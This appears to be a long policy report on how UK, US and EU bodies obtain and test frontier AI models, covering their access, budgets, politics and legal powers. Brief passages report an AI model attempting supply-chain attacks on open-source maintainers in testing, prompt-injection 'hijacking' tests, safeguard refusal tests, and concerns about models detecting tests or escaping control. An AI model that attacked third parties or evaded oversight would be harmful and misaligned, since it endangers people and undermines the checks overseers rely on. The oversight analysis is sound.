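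On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the change covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Donald Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). None of these reports mentions a written agreement, so Washington could make the same request again.

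Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI went 17 days without access, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. AISI's early test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November shows that at least one company had resumed giving it access.

### What AISI could do meanwhile

The request covered new models, so AISI could keep working on those it already had, such as GPT-6 Astra. In the simulations AISI published on 28 September, the model attempted an attack in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%), but in only 2 of 500 runs where internet access was prohibited (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*).

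AISI could also test Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to all customers on the same day as Mythos 5.1. AWS (2026), which sells access to Fable, says the two share the same underlying model, but Mythos keeps its full hacking and biology abilities. As a customer, AISI could measure Fable's reasoning and programming, and try to break its protections. But Fable blocks some of the hacking and biology work that governments most want AISI to assess. If AISI couldn't get past those blocks, it would learn little about what Mythos could do.

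The interruption may have prevented fewer AISI tests than it would have in a normal month, because AISI had already suspended related evaluations after the July incident.

### What access consists of

Access can range from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model itself. Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's computers, and starts by testing it through a customer account. If the model refuses, AISI learns that the safeguards stopped this request, but not whether the model has the skill. A customer account is best for studying what customers can do and how well the safeguards work. The company may also be able to see the questions, which is a problem for a test that is supposed to stay secret.

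To measure the skill itself, AISI needs a version without safeguards. A company can turn off the filters around a model or supply a "helpful-only" version that it hasn't trained to refuse. AISI has received both kinds. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's July tests were not on sale. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes AISI's access to helpful-only models in 2025. If the unprotected model breaks into the simulated hospital, AISI knows what a criminal could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections. AISI still has to test the protected version to find out how hard those protections are to defeat.

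Internal documents help explain test results. If a model fails a hacking test, the company's records might show that its developers removed hacking material from the training data, or that their own testers got better results with different tools. In 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers internal security information and data from the classifiers that detect dangerous messages, according to Ticong. Only internal records can show how much AI is speeding up a company's research. But the company chooses what to hand over, so an institute that relied on documents alone would only be relaying the company's account.

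A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently. With them, AISI could retrain the model to see whether a missing ability returns, look inside it for signs that it detects a test, and repeat the experiments years later. There is no public sign that AISI receives the weights of closed models. Companies have a good reason to refuse to share them, because each copy is another target for thieves. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, who has served as AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that even the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

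The time between a test and a model's release affects what the company can do about a finding. AISI has tested pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and Ticong reports that Anthropic changed its defences in response to earlier government tests. Time also limits which tests AISI can run. It had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was too short to study whether a model helps novices in a laboratory.

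RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. If so, another interruption like September's would do more damage than that one did.

### Could Britain guarantee access?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute has "no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models, and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British statute could require any company selling a frontier model in Britain to give AISI an unprotected version several weeks before launch. If the company refused, the government could fine it or ban the sale. Many companies would probably comply to keep their British customers.

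Such a law might still not have covered Mythos 5.1, because product laws usually apply when somebody sells or uses a product in the country, and Anthropic offered this one only to American organisations. Parliament can pass laws about conduct abroad, but they are hard to enforce against a company without people or assets in Britain. Anthropic has a London office, but a British court could achieve little by ordering its staff to hand over a model that only their American colleagues control. If the US government also banned the export, as it did in June, Anthropic would have to break one country's law to obey the other's, and it would almost certainly obey the American one.

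Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, so Britain could use domestic sales of Fable as grounds for demanding Mythos, but only if the statute applied to underlying models rather than to each product separately. Even then, the demand would conflict with American export controls, and a company could respond by launching late in Britain or not at all. Google DeepMind would find British law harder to avoid because its headquarters are in London.

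The European Union has a much larger market than Britain and legal powers over AI companies, but these did not guarantee it quick access either. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1. But ENISA doesn't hold the EU's powers over AI models, so this is only weak evidence against a law compelling access. Narayan was preparing changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches at companies running critical infrastructure, but his immediate plans did not include compulsory access.

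Through a treaty, Britain would deal directly with the government that made the request. In a memorandum of April 2024, the British and American institutes promised to test models jointly and share access to them, but it had no legal force and did not prevent the request. A treaty could set a deadline for American reviews and specify the security standards that British testers must meet. But any American government would insist on an exception for national security, the reason Washington gave for the request in September.

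Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web. The reversal a month later suggests that he was too pessimistic about the near term, but his reasoning still helps explain why the United States would be reluctant to promise permanent access.

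Joint testing may be easier to negotiate because the US government wouldn't have to let the UK test first. In 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But the UK would see only the models that the US government agreed to include, and might have to compromise on the tests. The UK institute's agreements with Germany and Australia cannot replace American cooperation, because neither country controls the leading closed models.

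Without an agreement, AISI can test a model as a customer once it goes on sale, within the company's terms of use. It may still find faults that the company can fix, but the public will already be using the model. It would also miss models with restricted access, such as Mythos 5.1.

AISI can also study open-weight models, and no government can take back copies AISI has already downloaded. In October AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective but warned that further training might undo it. Studying open models keeps AISI's staff in practice, but these models lag behind the best closed ones, so studying them could not have shown ministers what Mythos 5.1 could do.

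A weather service can observe the atmosphere without anyone's permission, which puts it in a much stronger position. The Met Office can release a balloon from Cornwall at any time, and satellites can pass over any country. It also needs foreign measurements, which other governments could withhold, but Britain supplies observations in return, so a country that ended the exchange would make its own forecasts worse. The closest thing AISI has to offer in return is its test results. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If Washington shuts AISI out, it loses some of the best outside testing of its own companies' models, and that prospect probably helped Narayan make his case.

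## The US centre for AI testing

AISI's American counterpart is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The centre has agreements to test models from five American companies before release, and its technical staff are well respected. But its budget is about a sixth of AISI's, and no law sets out its duties. In 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, and began to manage some of the centre's senior officials.

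### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October, following the order, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

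Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre kept testing models after its 2025 renaming, although it was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI. Its mandate did change. The current version, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The centre must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, search foreign systems for hidden backdoors, and help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. A body that defends American companies has a reason to judge their models more favourably than Chinese ones, so it matters whether outsiders can check its methods.

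### Money, staff and agreements

The centre had about $15 million for 2026, according to the think tank IFP. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernizing technology. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of the government's budget, but that comparison isn't very useful, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

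The estimate assumes a salary of about $195,000, while some Anthropic engineering jobs started at $315,000 in 2025. The centre has still hired well. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the centre test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that in April the centre had Anthropic's Mythos Preview,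 while CISA, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from hackers, was still waiting for it.

The centre therefore sees models early and in a form suited to testing. It has more trouble getting anyone to act on its findings, because no law requires companies or other agencies to do so. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the centre. The centre may have reported flaws in classified work that the companies couldn't mention, but readers cannot know. The centre may have more influence over federal purchasing, because it has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems that agencies might buy.

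Information about the agreements with companies has also become harder to find. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the three new agreements. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's news still did not include the announcement of them.

### How the centre tests Chinese models

Most of the centre's detailed public reports are about Chinese open-weight models, which it can run on its own servers without anyone's permission. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is a good example of the method. The centre chose its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the model did badly. It reran one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same result, which made a faulty setup unlikely. It then combined the scores with a technique from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each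 task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. The centre reports abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), Opus would have odds of 10^(199/400), or about 3.1 to 1, which is a 76% chance of success. GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

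On this scale, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American models that were two months old. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

| Test | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
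| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Held back | 44% | 60% | 78% |

PortBench tests how well a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. The centre built the test and has never published it, so no developer can train on it. A model that does well on public tests and badly on PortBench may have learned from material that resembles the public tests. It may also be worse at this kind of work, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

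The eight-month figure is less certain than it looks. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests the centre listed, and most of its deficit came from the three at the bottom of the table. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or see the ARC-AGI-2 questions, and the centre estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. ARC-AGI-2 was the only listed test of abstract reasoning, which counted for a fifth of the total. Other, equally reasonable weights could have produced a shorter lag, and the published margins of error don't account for the choice of weights.

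DeepSeek looked better on price. The centre found it cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and cost.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and at hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI, using its own short hacking tasks, separately found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. Because the two institutes used different tests, their agreement makes the hacking result much more convincing than either finding alone.

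Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. The centre seems to have given the model a fair chance. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, and for mathematics it adopted a prompt from Z.ai after finding that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The report also covered safeguards, on which Z.ai had published no results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked for working attacks on flawed software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It did better on hijacking, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document. None of the 31 public attacks the centre tried worked on GLM-5.2, and it withstood automated attacks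 better than the other open models tested, though less well than the American closed ones. The centre included the favourable hijacking result in its summary, which suggests it was not set on discrediting Chinese models.

The safeguard comparison is also limited by its small samples, and the American models ran behind their companies' filters while GLM-5.2 had none. This difference is fair for someone deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on their own computers, since a downloaded model comes without filters. The comparison doesn't cover the service that Z.ai sells, which the centre chose not to test.

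In July the centre and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

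The testers called these results preliminary, and they based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on the browser tasks alone. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on those tasks in the joint study and 21% in the centre's own report, published six days earlier. A difference of a few points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better at hacking.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly proposed 90 days. The order gives much of the testing work to other parts of the government. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and decide which models it covers. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results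 with developers and researchers, according to the summary in a letter by Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina.

Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A good argument for involving the NSA is that it knows things about cyberattacks that a standards agency doesn't. But officials can't use a classified result to correct a company's public claim about its model, and most of the hospitals and banks that have to defend themselves against attacks will never see it.

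### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Within two weeks of the order, export controls cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The cutoff lasted less than three weeks. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether, so Americans lost access too. Anthropic presumably did this because it couldn't check every customer's nationality.

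The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the restriction, and it appears to have tested the model only days earlier. According to Transformer, its work had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The centre's director, Chris Fall, held technical talks with Anthropic the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to restore access.

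This account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and the centre's findings on the two models are still secret. The government should explain why it lifted the restriction so soon if the tests found a serious danger, or why it imposed the restriction at all if they found none. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that day-to-day influence from outside interests and contradictory aims on regulation undermined trust in the administration's oversight.

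### What the centre stopped publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. The centre would continue testing and share its results with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. The government has not published the instruction.

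In a letter dated 26 June, Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the NSA in dealing with security threats, but argued that published results help researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The centre published again three weeks later, on 17 July, when it released an assessment of GLM-5.2 that it had finished on 8 July, according to CAISI (2026). The Kimi K3 results followed on 23 July. It later published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a page on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An Associated Press story of 8 November,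 published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was too broad in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

The centre had published very little about American models even before June. The latest report on an American model in NIST's list covers a joint pre-release test with AISI, from when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The instruction may have prevented new reports of this kind, but there was no regular series for it to end. It also didn't keep every American result secret, since the GLM-5.2 report gives scores for GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview's score for exploiting flaws in Chrome.

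The centre's reports stopped including findings on Chinese censorship at least a month before the reported instruction. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. Neither the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May nor the GLM-5.2 report included such results. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to explain the omission, because the AI Action Plan specifically required the centre to study censorship (Khanna, 2026).

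Any pause on Chinese models lasted at most about five weeks after the newspaper report. Either the instruction never covered them or officials had relaxed it by mid-July. The larger gap is in published results on American models. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but the public has seen only a handful.

### Directors and the White House

Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026 and was removed within four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Fall took over and resigned in July. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director,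 and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

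The administration says it had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department and needed the centre's leaders closer to where it makes AI decisions. Events in 2026 support this argument. In April some agencies had Mythos Preview while CISA did not, and in June officials restricted two models with little regard for the centre's tests. Working closer to officials could help the centre get test results to them before they decide. Some people also told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. Britain has a similar arrangement in one respect, since AISI's chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister.

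But the White House can get advice from the centre without controlling its staff or publications. AISI has kept publishing awkward results while advising ministers. Cairncross reportedly helped to halt the centre's public reports in June, and his office was behind the September request to withhold new models from AISI. An official responsible for a policy benefits when the evidence about it looks good. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the centre has published so few results that outsiders would struggle to notice.

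A safer arrangement would give the White House the centre's results immediately and leave appointments and publication decisions to NIST. Officials could still withhold details that would help an attacker, such as a working method for breaking into a particular system.

### Proposals to fund or replace the centre

The administration has asked for more money for the centre. Its 2027 budget request included $27 million, mainly to test frontier models faster and do more work on Chinese ones. That is close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version, and the administration drew up the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. NIST could also move money internally. IFP reports that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible, so the centre's small budget is partly a choice by NIST and the Commerce Department.

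The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's existing work into law and authorize $20 million a year. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule capped the amount. The bill would also make it harder for a future administration to abolish the centre, and would commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in the Energy, State or War Department, because NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, mainly promotes economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and experience with national security work.

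The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state AI laws, and by July it had little chance of passing as a single bill.

The administration has considered giving more of the work to the companies. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. The companies have the expertise and money for this. American stockbrokers already have a self-regulatory body, FINRA, but it operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission,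 a public agency that can overrule it. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration hasn't explained how it will check that they comply.

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that go much further, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator for frontier AI within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

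| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act is the most interesting of the three for a testing body. The draft would let evaluators inside a company see how it trains its models and how much of its research is already done by AI. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But the Act has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

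Any of the three would make it harder for companies to refuse a test, but placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would not by itself free it from the president's control. In June the department already had enough power to force a model off the market, and it used that power without giving much weight to its own testers' findings. A law could require officials to consider the centre's findings before they block or approve a model, and to publish their reasons if they disagree.

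## The EU AI Office

AISI and the US centre test models that companies choose to lend them, but since August 2026 the European AI Office has been able to order a company to hand over documents or a model, and to fine it for refusing. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It is much less clear how well the Office can test what it receives. By early December it had sent AI companies many questions, but there was no public sign that it had reproduced any of their results.

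### What the Office can demand

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*. Developers of the most advanced models must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure the model and report serious incidents.

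For the first year, the Office could not penalize anyone. It received information from the companies and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments did not delay the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

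Those powers escalate. The Office starts by requesting information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Office suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

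Fines can reach 3% of turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates a model. The Commission issues a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a conversation. The company's own employees may have less access than this. The company must not impose limits that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which keeps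 held-back tests secret. On paper, this is far better access than AISI is known to have had to any closed model.

The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

Outside scientists can prompt the Office to act. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts for two-year terms, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model if a simple majority agrees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The alert must give reasons and the relevant facts. The Office may then demand information, evaluate the model or place it in the most heavily regulated class, but it doesn't have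 to. The panel can also ask the Office to seek information from a company if just a third of its members agree. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, whether people can still monitor them, and AI that helps to build its successors, according to the Commission.

### What companies submit under the Code of Practice

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that explains how to meet the Act's requirements. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

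Under the Code's safety chapter, a company gives the Office two main documents. The first is a framework explaining how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The framework must also name who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines these duties in detail. The second document is a report on each model, normally due by the time the model goes on sale. It describes the model, justifies releasing it and gives the results of the company's evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After a serious incident, the company has between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm, to send a first report.

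The company must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process, and the company initially makes that comparison itself. The second is for a company that searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator, which is plausible because there are so few. Even when neither exception applies, the company picks the evaluator.

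The samples help a reader spot a badly run test. They might show, for example, that the company counted a model's refusal to answer as a lack of ability. But five samples are too few to check a score. If the company had marked one answer in five wrongly, five random samples would all be correctly marked about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). To reproduce the score, the Office would need the full set of questions, the tools, the token budget, the marking rules and the same version of the model. It has the power to demand all of these. It also needs people who can run the test and tell whether the company seriously tried to elicit the model's abilities.

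In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, a group of nonprofits and researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They said the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The safety unit

The Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She said that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. By comparison, AISI, which does not impose fines or prepare legal cases, has more than 100 technical staff.

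Recruitment has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had about 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, apparently 2025. By August 2026 it had roughly 165, according to the trade site Forkast, so it seems to have reached its target of 160 several months late. But it has attracted some strong researchers. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, who came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

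In July 2026 the European Commission advertised for more enforcement staff. It expects to offer about 40 contract posts during 2027, if the EU budget allows (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). These would be a large addition, but most will come too late for the Office's first year of enforcement. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the open letter, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

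The Commission doesn't appear to publish a separate budget for the safety unit. The best public guide to its spending on tests is a set of contracts worth €9.08 million.

### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six lots of technical help with assessing AI models. Five lots cover specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. The sixth pays for software and cloud computing to test AI agents. The hacking lot was worth about €2 million, and the lots for weapons and loss of control were worth about €1.8 million each.

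The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists similar tasks for each of the five dangers. The contractor holds workshops with the Office to work out how a model could do harm and what test result should cause concern. It then adapts existing public tests and builds new ones that only the Commission may use. It writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk, briefs the Office regularly on new models and incidents, and carries out red-teaming or human uplift studies on request.

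Announcements and press reports identify winners for three of the lots:

| Work | Known contractors |
|---|---|
| Weapons | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| Loss of control | METR, among others |
| Wider harms to society | Technopolis Group and partners |

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* promises assessments of frontier models as well as tests. Over three years, SecureBio (2026), which specializes in biological threats, plans to adapt its Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests where existing ones leave gaps, and measure how well human experts do on them. Anthropic has already published its models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the new private tests are more likely to give the Office information that a company hasn't already provided.

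If all the contracts last three years, the tender is worth about €3 million a year, or roughly 4% of AISI's annual budget. The comparison is unfair to the Office because AISI's figure includes salaries and much else. But AISI's Zero Energy hacking test took five months to build and OpenAI's models soon solved it, so €2 million won't pay for many replacements.

### Who checks the contractors?

Under the rules of July 2026, when the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare its interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The model's developer can object to the choice of expert.

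However, the Commission only has to consider these links, so it could still appoint a firm that had worked for a developer six months earlier. For example, METR examined internal data at Anthropic in 2026, and the Commission would have to consider any contract for that work before asking METR to evaluate an Anthropic model. The contractors also won their contracts before these rules existed, and a firm that only writes tests may not count as an expert evaluating a model on the Commission's behalf.

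Some people and organisations have more than one role. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel, so he could vote for an alert that leads to paid work for his organisation. Panel members must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Technopolis Group helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice and now develops tests to support enforcement. Neither case suggests misconduct. The field has few experts, and excluding everyone with a connection would leave the Office with less capable ones.

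That shortage is also the best reason to hire contractors. A virologist who can write a good test may not want a temporary job in Brussels, and the Office doesn't need a virologist every week. Contractors can start sooner than new officials, and the Office can replace a poor contractor when the contract ends. The US centre also buys biological tests from SecureBio.

The shared supplier is also a weakness, because two governments that use one firm's tests may repeat the same mistake. When contractors leave, the written test questions remain, but much of the contractors' experience is lost, such as knowing which prompts failed and why a strange score was probably a bug.

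The AI Office needs a few engineers to rerun a sample of each contractor's tests and try to get higher scores. This would be its equivalent of NOAA's trials of commercial satellite data. Without this check, the Office will depend on its contractors' judgement instead of the AI companies', which is better but still leaves it with little judgement of its own.

### The first months of enforcement

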